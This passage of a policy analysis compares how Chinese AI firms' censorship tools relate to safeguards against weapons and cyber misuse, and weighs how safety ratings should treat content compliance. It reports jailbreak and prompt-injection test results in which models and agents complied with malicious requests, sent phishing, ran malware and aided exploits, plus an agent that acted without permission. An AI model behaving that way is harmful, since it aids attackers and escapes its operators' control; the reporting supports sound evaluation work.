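The Institute's researchers looked for similar evidence on each Chinese firm's flagship model. The table shows what they found up to 3 June 2026, including Z.ai's answers to a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not return.

| Subject | DeepSeek V4 | Z.ai GLM-5 | Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Nothing | A statement about the version tested, without details | Nothing |
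| Cyberattacks | Nothing | A score on a public benchmark, outside any risk assessment | Nothing |
| Automated AI research | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scheming and misalignment | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Manipulation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Elicitation methods | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outside testing before release | No public mention | None commissioned | No public mention |
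| Public bug bounty | None found | None found | None found |

Of the three developers, only Z.ai has anything to examine. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 tasks that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai included the score in its technical report, but the Future of Life Institute did not count it as risk assessment. Anthropic used the same benchmark, along with other tests, to assess the cyber risks of Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Z.ai published no conclusion about how dangerous GLM-5 is. A rater could still use Z.ai's score as evidence of what GLM-5 can do.

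The other entry for GLM-5 is harder to interpret. The Institute reports that Z.ai released the same version of the model that went through its final round of safety evaluations, and it uses the same wording for Anthropic and OpenAI. It then gives pages of detail about those two firms' evaluations, but it found no details of Z.ai's. Since Z.ai has no public safety framework, its evaluations could have been weapons-related tests or the content tests that Chinese providers have to run anyway.

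The Institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing signs of misalignment in its models more openly than its Chinese peers, and for its handling of an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. This suggests that Alibaba studies and sometimes discloses how its systems misbehave, even though the Institute found no scheming tests for Qwen 3.5 Max.

Some of the gaps in the table also appear at companies outside China. None of the nine companies in the Index had published an independent review of its own safety evaluations or a human uplift trial for its current flagship model. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that tests whether people with access to a model get further with a dangerous task than people without it. Mistral, like DeepSeek and Alibaba, disclosed no dangerous-capability tests for its flagship model.

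Other organisations have done some testing in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped draft TC260-003, has published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and test results with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that also monitors the risks of AI models. A rater can learn from outside tests what a model can do, but not whether its developer checked before release.

### Why do the firms publish so little?

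A Chinese firm may publish no test results because it ran no tests, because it kept the results private, or because it reported them only to the state. A ratings table shows the same blank in all three cases, although they call for different judgements of the firm. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

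Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, though that answer doesn't cover tests by its own staff. This is the only direct evidence that a firm did no work on catastrophic risk. The rest of the argument is based on incentives. National rules do not require tests for dangerous capabilities, and firms can meet the loose industry commitments without running any. The Institute also criticises all three firms for deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI. If that is right, the firms have had little reason to run such tests before the government requires them.

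Some evidence suggests that firms run tests but do not publish the results. Z.ai and Alibaba both have dedicated safety teams, and Alibaba divides the work between the team behind its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Z.ai also has measures against threats from the internal use of its models. But a safety team at a Chinese firm may spend most of its time on content, so having one is weak evidence that the firm works on weapons risks. A firm might reasonably withhold the questions and answers from biological tests to avoid helping attackers, but this would not explain why it does not even mention that it ran a test.

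The law also affects what firms publish. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Without a similar duty, a Chinese firm could do the same assessments as an American competitor and publish none of them. But legal duties explain only part of the difference in what firms publish, because Anthropic published its first catastrophic-risk policy in 2023, before California had such a law.

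Chinese firms could be reporting tests for dangerous capabilities only to the state, since they already submit safety assessments when they file. But under TC260-003, the assessment report was to follow its chapter on training data, generated content and refusals, so a complete report could have omitted dangerous capabilities. None of the rules the Institute describes requires firms to report such tests to officials, though firms could brief officials informally without leaving a public record. Governments elsewhere also test models confidentially. OpenAI told the Institute that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, including in some tests by the American and British governments' AI institutes. The difference is that OpenAI disclosed that those tests took place.

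Mistral, which has no Chinese regulator to report to, has published as little about dangerous capabilities as DeepSeek has. This also weakens the case for secret reporting as a general explanation. Ordinary neglect could explain why both companies have published so little.

The public evidence makes it somewhat more likely that the firms did not test than that they tested without disclosing it, mainly because they have had little reason to test. This evidence is weak and differs between firms. Z.ai has confirmed that it commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before release, while DeepSeek has made no statement either way.

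## Do the same mechanisms serve censorship and protection from serious misuse?

Chinese developers have published little about dangerous capabilities, but any firm that has filed a chatbot with regulators has had to filter data, train its model to refuse, and monitor its users. Some of that work could also make it harder to use the model to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, because much of the engineering is the same. The two uses differ mainly in what the tools must detect and how hard people try to get past them.

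### Data filtering

A developer can use the same software to remove political material and weapons knowledge from its training data. The filters and sample checks work the same way for any category.

Writing the categories for censorship and for serious misuse takes different knowledge, though. An annotator with a little training can recognise a call to overthrow the government, but only a virologist can judge whether a paper on how a virus spreads would help an attacker. Most such papers are lawful and useful to other scientists, and a developer that removed too many would end up with a model that is bad at biology.

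Random sampling, which the Chinese standard recommends, is also better at catching common material than rare material. It may be enough for slander, since a few insults among millions of ordinary pages probably won't change the model much. A handful of detailed weapons protocols could matter far more, and a sample of 4,000 items would probably miss them.

Political control also depends on what the developer puts into the training data. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found state-controlled media in such data. Training on these media can make a model's answers more favourable to the leaders and institutions they promote. Weapons filtering has no equivalent, because the developer only wants to remove material.

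### Training the model to refuse

Developers also fine-tune the model to decline certain requests. Alibaba's Qwen team has published a guard model, Qwen3Guard, that can help with this. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers against a list of prohibited categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using it as a training signal. The model in training wrote answers, Qwen3Guard judged whether they were safe, and training rewarded the safe ones. The team found that this made the model substantially safer while keeping it helpful. By changing what the guard model counts as unsafe, a developer could use the same method to train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents or about June 1989.

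Censorship and protection from weapons misuse require different training. Because of the must-answer questions, a Chinese developer has to teach its model acceptable answers about China as well as refusals. For weapons, the developer has to teach the model to tell ordinary chemistry from weapons work, which requires examples from people who know both the science and how an attacker would use it.

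The developer also has to plan for different opponents in the two cases. Liu and colleagues draw on work by the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who showed that censorship can work through friction, or making information harder to get. Most people then give up, and the censor can tolerate the few who don't. A safeguard against biological weapons has to work against determined people, because they are the most likely to do harm. Refusal training that satisfies a censor could therefore be much too weak to stop a serious attacker.

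*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found that DeepSeek's R1 model gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and attributed this to a lack of extensive safety training. There was also some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, DeepSeek's earlier model. If so, training R1 to reason may have removed some of the refusals it started with. China's content rules already applied to DeepSeek when it released R1 in January 2025, but they had not led the company to train the model thoroughly against harmful requests.

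### Classifiers that check what users ask

Qwen3Guard can also screen live conversations. One version judges a whole prompt or answer, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, so that the service can stop it partway through. The guard model has nine categories:

- violence, including how to make, acquire or use weapons
- non-violent crime, such as hacking and drug production
- sexual content
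- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, such as discrimination, hate speech and extremism
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- attempts to get past a model's safeguards (for prompts only)

Qwen3Guard has no separate category for biological and chemical weapons, which would presumably come under violence, together with ordinary guns. A firm using it could therefore count the prompts it had blocked for violence, but not how many of them concerned a pathogen.

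Qwen3Guard's political category is narrowly defined, but the classifier seems to flag more than the definition covers. The category is limited to deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. A true account of the 1989 crackdown would be acceptable under this definition. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for Taiwanese users, examined 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard had flagged, and 18 were about politics. One asked the model to play the President of Taiwan and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine and what it meant for relations with China.

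The sample is small, and the researchers used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe. The loose mode treats it as safe and might have made fewer of these mistakes. The Qwen team's labelling of the training data could explain the pattern. Other Qwen models did most of the labelling, with a small set of human labels as a reference, so Qwen3Guard may have inherited those models' political caution without anyone writing it into the policy.

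The two modes also show how easily one classifier can serve different policies. On a test based on OpenAI's moderation data, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 81.3 out of 100 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. F1 penalises both missed harms and false alarms. On the Aegis test, the same model scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Neither mode is more accurate in general, because the two tests define unsafe content differently.

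Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, introduced in 2025, are a useful comparison because they are designed mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that lists what the classifiers should block and allow, and used language models to turn it into training examples. Qwen's method is broadly similar. Its team wrote keywords for each category, used language models to generate prompts from them, and paired dangerous prompts with harmless ones of the same form. The team's example pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake.

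A classifier trained on that pair learns not to react to the word "make". A weapons classifier also has to distinguish between chemistry questions that look equally harmless to a non-chemist. Anthropic also had outsiders spend thousands of hours trying to get past an early version of its classifiers. A Chinese firm with Qwen's pipeline could do both, but it would have to hire chemists and people to attack the classifier.

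### Reviewing the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* that September, describes how DeepSeek's chatbot service reviews answers. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to DeepSeek-V3 with written safety standards. V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them, and the service can then withdraw the answer. This would explain why China Media Project's researchers saw a DeepSeek answer about the Jiangyou protests start to appear and then vanish.

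V3 uses 11 standards, and the same review covers politics and weapons. One standard requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". Another prohibits advice on illegal activities, including cybercrime and the manufacture of weapons and controlled biochemicals. Others deal with insults, invented phone numbers, earthquake predictions, and ways to bypass network restrictions, which in China would include the state's blocks on foreign websites.

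The prompt doesn't list the local policies that the political standard refers to, or specify which biochemical questions are dangerous under the weapons standard. V3 has to rely on its training for both. It only reviews conversations that match the keyword list, so the system also depends on the list's writers, who may have known more about forbidden topics than about laboratory methods. V3 identifies by number each standard that an answer breaks, so DeepSeek could count political and weapons-related withdrawals separately.

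DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 with and without this system. Its in-house test had 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek also used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests on which a higher score means a safer model. The figures for other firms' models include any filters those firms' services applied.

| Model | Unsafe answers, in-house test | Refusals, in-house test | HarmBench safety score |
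|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 89.3 |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 83.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 72.7 |

The filter cut R1's unsafe answers by about two-thirds, so a filter used for censorship can also prevent much ordinary harm. It did this mostly by refusing to answer. R1's refusals rose by 21.7 percentage points while its unsafe answers fell by 16.7, so the share of safe and informative answers dropped from 69.2% to 64.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave slightly more unsafe answers than R1 with the filter, but refused far less often.

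These results are less informative about catastrophic risk. The in-house questions cover discrimination, crime, harm to individuals, and ethics. DeepSeek's description of these categories mentions terrorism and cybercrime, but not biological weapons, chemical weapons, or political topics. R1's HarmBench score of 35.0 makes it look more dangerous than it was. DeepSeek found that R1 did badly partly because it wrote out copyrighted song lyrics on request, which HarmBench counts as unsafe.

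### Suspending accounts

A service that suspends users for repeated political prompts already has much of what it needs to deal with serious misuse, including accounts, logs and moderators. But the rule that triggers a suspension would have to change. By counting forbidden messages, the service can catch someone who keeps asking about a banned protest, but a person planning an attack might send only questions that pass the filters. Investigators would have to look for a pattern over weeks or across several accounts, and would need to know what planning an attack involves.

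A firm that took misuse seriously would also need a way to restore access for legitimate users. Vaccine researchers and security engineers ask questions that look dangerous, and an automatic ban would lock them out. A censor has less reason to build an appeals process, because few users can claim a professional need for censored material that the authorities would accept.

### What remains after someone downloads the weights

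DeepSeek's entire risk-control system runs on the company's servers. Someone who downloads R1's weights does not get the keyword list, the V3 review or the account records. This is why DeepSeek reported its results both with and without the system. The company advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar system, and notes that they can write their own safety standards for it. A hospital in Europe could keep the weapons standard and drop the one on local policies. If it ran R1 without such a system, the model's HarmBench score would be 35.0 instead of the 89.3 reported with risk control.

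Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets what the model learned in training, including any content control that the firm trained into it to pass the Chinese assessment. Liu and colleagues tested most of the models through their developers' services, so they couldn't tell which refusals came from the weights and which came from filters around them. But the two small open-weight models in their study, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, together refused 36.8% of political requests set in China and 22.2% of the same requests set in another country.

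Even trained behaviour isn't permanent. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* points out that people can strip open models of any guardrails, including propaganda that the Chinese government requires. Trained refusals in an open model therefore protect against careless or casual misuse, and against firms that deploy the model unchanged, but much less against a skilled attacker, wherever the developer is based.

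### The American government's tests

If content control also protected against misuse, heavily censored models should resist malicious requests fairly well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, has measured both censorship and resistance to malicious requests in the same models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results, released on 30 September 2025.

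CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model past its safeguards. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

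CAISI's political test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were still fairly low. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

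CAISI has since tested three more Chinese models, but it has not published both measures again.

| Model | Published | Malicious requests | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | R1-0528 complied with 94% under a jailbreak (American models: 8%) | Four times as many as American models |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Not reported | Agreed with about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English |
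| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | Safeguards did not block offensive cyber work | Not reported |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but hardly censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions to the test by then, so the evaluation's 26% figure isn't comparable with the earlier DeepSeek figures. The difference between languages also matters for misuse. A government that worries mainly about its own citizens can accept controls that work best in Chinese, but a safeguard against weapons has to work in every language an attacker might use.

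NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) and carry out attacks without objecting. It averaged 32.2% on a test of exploit development, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

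The institutes switched off the American models' service-level safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 doesn't compare how well the two countries' models refuse. It does show that a firm can release a model with real offensive ability and no effective barrier to using it. An earlier Moonshot model was heavily censored in Chinese, which suggests that the firm had put much more work into political control than into cyber safeguards.

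### How far to trust the CAISI results

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to assess "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. CAISI is also the American AI industry's main point of contact with the government on testing. In the DeepSeek announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. An agency in this position could make Chinese models look bad through its choice of tests, without falsifying any result.

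CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese firm. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it chose the benchmarks before it saw the results. CAISI's main finding about malicious requests also agrees with evidence from people who don't share the agency's interest. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 often gave harmful answers, and DeepSeek found in its own tests that R1 on its own gave more unsafe answers than any of the other firms' models in the comparison.

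The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own computers rather than through the vendors' services, which would have left out DeepSeek's risk-control system. But GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI presumably reached them through their developers' services, which may have their own filters. Part of the difference between 94% and 8% could therefore come from testing DeepSeek without its service's safeguards and the other two models with theirs. The 94% is still the relevant figure for anyone who wants to run DeepSeek's weights themselves.

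The political result also came from the weights, so those narratives were part of the model, not added by an outside filter. A foreign firm that downloads a DeepSeek model could therefore get the slanted answers without the filter that blocks many harmful ones.

These tests are strong evidence that political control doesn't automatically make a model resistant to misuse, but weaker evidence on whether it helps a little. Repeating an official narrative isn't a refusal, and a developer could produce that behavior through the choice of training data, without any refusal training. A better test would measure how often the same model refuses political and malicious requests, and how well each kind of refusal withstands attempts to get around it.

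### Are strict models also robust?

Liu and colleagues carried out part of such a test in 2026 on ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. In one experiment, they compared 58 requests for help with political harm, such as rigging an election or spying on dissidents, with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests.

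That result could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of these divisions (p = 0.243) produce a difference at least as large. The result also depends heavily on which American models are included. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference falls to −0.9 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics or especially lax about other harms.

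In another experiment, the researchers ran an automated search for rewordings that would get a model to answer political requests it had first refused. The search succeeded for 74.5% of the English requests that the Chinese models had refused. Across all the models, how often a model refused had essentially no relation to how hard its refusals were to overcome. Several Chinese models had some of the highest refusal rates, but rewording easily overcame their refusals. Claude and Gemini refused fairly often, though less than the strictest Chinese models, and their refusals were much harder to overcome. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the requests were all political, so the results don't show how the models would handle a request about a pathogen. They are still a good reason not to treat a high refusal rate as a sign of strong safeguards.

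### Do the two kinds of refusal share a cause inside the model?

A model might refuse a political question and a weapons question through the same internal process. If so, training on either subject could strengthen both kinds of refusal, and removing political censorship could weaken the model's protection against misuse. If the processes are separate, a developer could change one without much effect on the other.

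There is some reason to expect censorship and protection from misuse to share a mechanism. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that, in each of 13 open chat models, refusals of many kinds of harmful request depended on one internal feature. A model might use the same feature for political refusals, but the study mostly tested requests about ordinary harms and crimes.

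An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that censorship and protection from misuse can at least have separate triggers, though they studied the models' behaviour and not their internals. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy, and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels. A petition is no more dangerous in one city than in another, so a general caution about harm can't explain the difference.

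American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. Some sensitivity about China can therefore arise without Chinese regulation. The Chinese models also sidestepped 23% of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

The models also seemed able to make distinctions that their refusals didn't reflect. Censors in China have historically been more concerned about organised action than about criticism, but the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked to classify the requests rather than fulfil them, the three models that completed the task identified such criticism 95.2% of the time. The researchers suggest three possible explanations for the extra refusals: developers being cautious because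 the rules are vague, effects of the training data, or spillover from safety training on related harms. Only spillover would mean that harm training had strengthened political refusals, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Models deliberately made less censored offer another way to study the question. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer the political questions that the original avoided. Perplexity reported that the new model reasoned about as well as R1, but reasoning scores don't measure protection from misuse. Testing that would require comparing how the two models respond to the same malicious requests, with both running without outside filters.

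Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 in the other direction to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Ticong reports that, according to Huawei, the model blocks nearly all common threats and is harder to jailbreak. A rater would need to know how many of those threats were political before treating the claim as evidence of protection from serious misuse.

### How much of the capacity transfers

Most of the software and much of the staff's experience can transfer from censorship to misuse protection. DeepSeek's review system would work with a different set of standards, and Qwen's method of generating examples would work for a category on pathogens. A firm that already has these tools could probably build a weapons safeguard faster than one starting without them, but it would still lack scientific expertise, test questions based on that expertise, and practice against determined attackers.

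Whether a firm does the extra work seems to depend more on the firm than on the Chinese rules. Alibaba and DeepSeek face the same content requirements, but their models scored differently on HarmBench in DeepSeek's own tests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 83.0, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, while DeepSeek's R1 alone scored 35.0 and V3 alone 67.0. Copyright questions account for part of that difference, and none of these scores measures help with biological weapons specifically. But Qwen2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than R1 on the in-house test, with about as many refusals. A Chinese firm can evidently protect users from ordinary harms about as well as its American competitors, but its compliance with the content rules is not enough to show that it has done so.

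## Should content compliance earn credit, or be left out of the score?

A firm that controls its chatbot's political content already has some of what it needs to prevent serious misuse, and a rater has to decide how much credit, if any, that deserves. Few people have argued the question in print. The four arguments for credit here were reconstructed for this analysis, although named people hold some of their premises.

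The effect on a firm's grade depends on how the rater awards the credit. The Future of Life Institute averages six domain scores to get each firm's overall score. If its reviewers had raised each Chinese firm's grade in one domain by a full letter for its content work, the firm's overall score would have risen by 0.17. Z.ai and Alibaba would have moved from D- to D, and DeepSeek would still have failed. Adding a seventh domain for content compliance would have a much larger effect. With an A in that domain, Z.ai would have scored about 1.33 instead of 0.88, level with Meta's actual 1.32, without doing any new work on weapons or loss of control.

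### Harms that raters already count

Most of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard would worry people anywhere. They include terrorist propaganda, leaks of personal information and harm to users' mental health, which presumably covers encouragement of self-harm. Raters look for the same harms at firms outside China. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual abuse material involving children, and pointed to lawsuits that link OpenAI's products to suicide. If a firm loses marks for such failures, it should earn marks for preventing them, whatever local law calls the work.

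A model could pass the Chinese assessment and still handle suicidal users badly, because the pass rate covers all 31 risks together.

For these harms, raters have better evidence than the Chinese assessment, because they can put the same benchmark questions to every firm's model. They therefore don't need to credit the assessment on the grounds, which a supporter might offer, that weak evidence is better than none. The Institute's reviewers used such benchmark results and called Alibaba's stronger than expected. Alibaba and Z.ai both received a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F). A rater who also added marks for passing the Chinese assessment would reward the same work twice. The argument for credit therefore justifies rewarding firms for preventing ordinary harms, in a rating broad enough to include them, but not for passing the assessment.

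### Evidence of working capacity

Another argument is based on how compliance is enforced, through tests before launch, monitoring afterwards, and a regulator that can keep a product off the market. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk want something similar in their own countries. The Institute's panel concluded that self-governance was no longer enough to make frontier safety credible and that external verification was needed. In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview with Brian Tse, head of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution called China's pre-launch testing rules stronger than any American requirement, but added that leading American firms did roughly as much anyway.

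In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, Z.ai reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had tested this in the past year. It also reported a live emergency drill, a round-the-clock duty roster, and 24-hour government contacts for particular risks such as biological threats or cyberattacks. The Institute can't verify these answers, but if they are true, Z.ai could respond quickly to a model that turned out to be dangerous.

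Credit for capacity can also reward censorship, depending on what the rater measures. A firm can improve its grade by censoring more if an indicator measures the number of moderators, the size of the keyword library or the refusal rate, but not if it measures how fast the firm could withdraw a model that had started giving people help with pathogens.

Z.ai may have built its emergency system because a political slip would damage the company, but that seems a poor reason to withhold credit. Sprinklers that a factory installed to satisfy its insurer still put out fires. The rater only needs evidence that the system works for severe risks. That evidence has to come from outside the content assessment, because content controls transfer only partly to serious misuse.

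The regulator's power to stop a launch is harder to credit to any one firm. It applies equally to every provider that has to file, so crediting it wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. American officials can stop a product too. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, citing national security, but it would be odd to raise Anthropic's grade because of that order.

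The Chinese regulator also has few rules for deciding when to stop a model with dangerous capabilities. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law. According to the summary, Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on "timely reporting to the government".

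### A bias towards one legal culture

Foreign raters give much of their credit for policies that firms voluntarily publish, and Chinese firms may have less reason to write them. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that technology and policy circles in Chinese cities are closely intertwined, whereas Silicon Valley and Washington seem to him to have quite different cultures. A firm with regular access to officials may privately settle matters that an American competitor would address in a public framework.

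The Future of Life Institute acknowledged the problem in its summer 2025 Index, which graded two Chinese firms and failed both. It noted that it was scoring firms on norms "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture", and that firms in China relied less on self-governance because the country already regulated advanced AI.

Firms can also drop voluntary policies when they become inconvenient, which they mostly can't do with laws. Axios reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, blamed the industry's poor grades on a lack of regulation. Anyone who wants binding rules should be uneasy about a rubric that gives credit for a revocable promise but not for obeying a law.

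One objection is that Chinese firms do make voluntary promises. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese industry commitments of 2024, which 17 companies signed, with the Seoul commitments. The two sets are similar and sometimes use identical language. The Seoul organisers had also approached Chinese companies before the summit, though only Zhipu signed.

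Singer's account also shows why a Chinese pledge may not be voluntary in the usual sense, since a firm that signs one may be agreeing to an early version of binding rules. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry led the 2024 effort. The same alliance had produced a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

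But legal culture doesn't explain every gap. The Future of Life Institute asked firms whether they had a plan to keep highly advanced AI controllable. Z.ai answered that it had an internal plan but hadn't published it because the field was developing rapidly and solutions were still uncertain. A firm in any country could give that reason. Mistral, which works under European law, also scored below all three Chinese firms, so the rubric doesn't simply reward firms for being Western.

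The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have expressed mixed views on whether obeying the law is evidence of a firm's own diligence. The Institute reported that reviewers for the winter 2025 edition commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires, and it gave content labelling and incident reporting as examples of binding duties. The summer 2026 edition is less favourable. It attributes the three Chinese firms' ratings largely to "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", and describes their deference to government on highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

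Both reactions make sense, because people use ratings for different purposes. Someone who wants to know how well a firm protects the public shouldn't care whether it ran a test voluntarily or because a regulator required it. Compliance is little help, though, to someone trying to predict how the firm will behave where the law sets no requirements, for instance with a powerful model that only its own staff use. The same is true of American and European firms, now that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act make some safety work compulsory.

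The legal-culture argument supports accepting a wider range of evidence. If a Chinese firm tested a model for help with biological weapons because officials told it to, and let a rater see the results in confidence, the test should count as much as one that an American firm ran voluntarily and published. But the argument concerns why a firm ran a test and whom it told, so it doesn't justify counting a test for insults to the national image as a test for dangerous capabilities.

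### Different societies, different limits

Democracies also disagree about what people and machines may say. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama give several examples. Brazil temporarily blocked the platform X in 2024 after it refused to ban accounts that the government accused of spreading election misinformation. EU rules require companies to mitigate "negative effects on society as a whole". A U.S. executive order requires models that the federal government buys to follow "ideological neutrality". Someone who favors giving credit for content compliance could argue that China's list of prohibited content is one more local answer to a question that has no universal answer, and that a foreign rater should respect a firm for following it.

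This argument is persuasive for some of the list, since a foreign rater has no special authority to decide how much gore or vulgarity another society should tolerate. It is much less persuasive for limits that the people affected can't safely contest, because the survival of those limits is poor evidence that people accept them. A federal judge struck down a California law against political deepfakes on free-speech grounds, but Chinese users have no comparable remedy. According to the legal scholar Ge Chen, whose work Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama draw on, Chinese courts and officials both interpret terms such as "social order" broadly, and national laws criminalise speech that the government thinks could disrupt the Communist Party's monopoly on power. A campaign against the content rules might itself count as prohibited content.

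A defender could reply that people in China contest rules in less public ways. ChinAI notes that Zhang's interview covers how experts shaped amendments to the Interim Measures. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese intellectuals have considerable leeway on their own subjects, within fuzzy limits and as long as the leadership hasn't taken a clear position. Governments elsewhere can also pressure speech with little accountability. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama recall that President Trump answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta had loosened its moderation because of his threats.

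The reply shows that China differs from the democracies in degree, but the difference is large. The experts who advise on a draft are not the users who later ask about June 1989 and get a refusal. The argument is also weaker outside China. When a Chinese firm publishes a model's weights, some of the model's political limits reach users in other countries, who had no part in choosing those limits and whose laws may protect the speech they restrict.

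Even someone who fully accepts pluralism should hesitate to give credit for content compliance. If societies may legitimately differ over whether a chatbot should protect the national image, a rater has no reason to reward Alibaba for protecting it or to penalize Meta for not trying. Pluralism therefore supports leaving political content out of the score.

### The case for leaving it out

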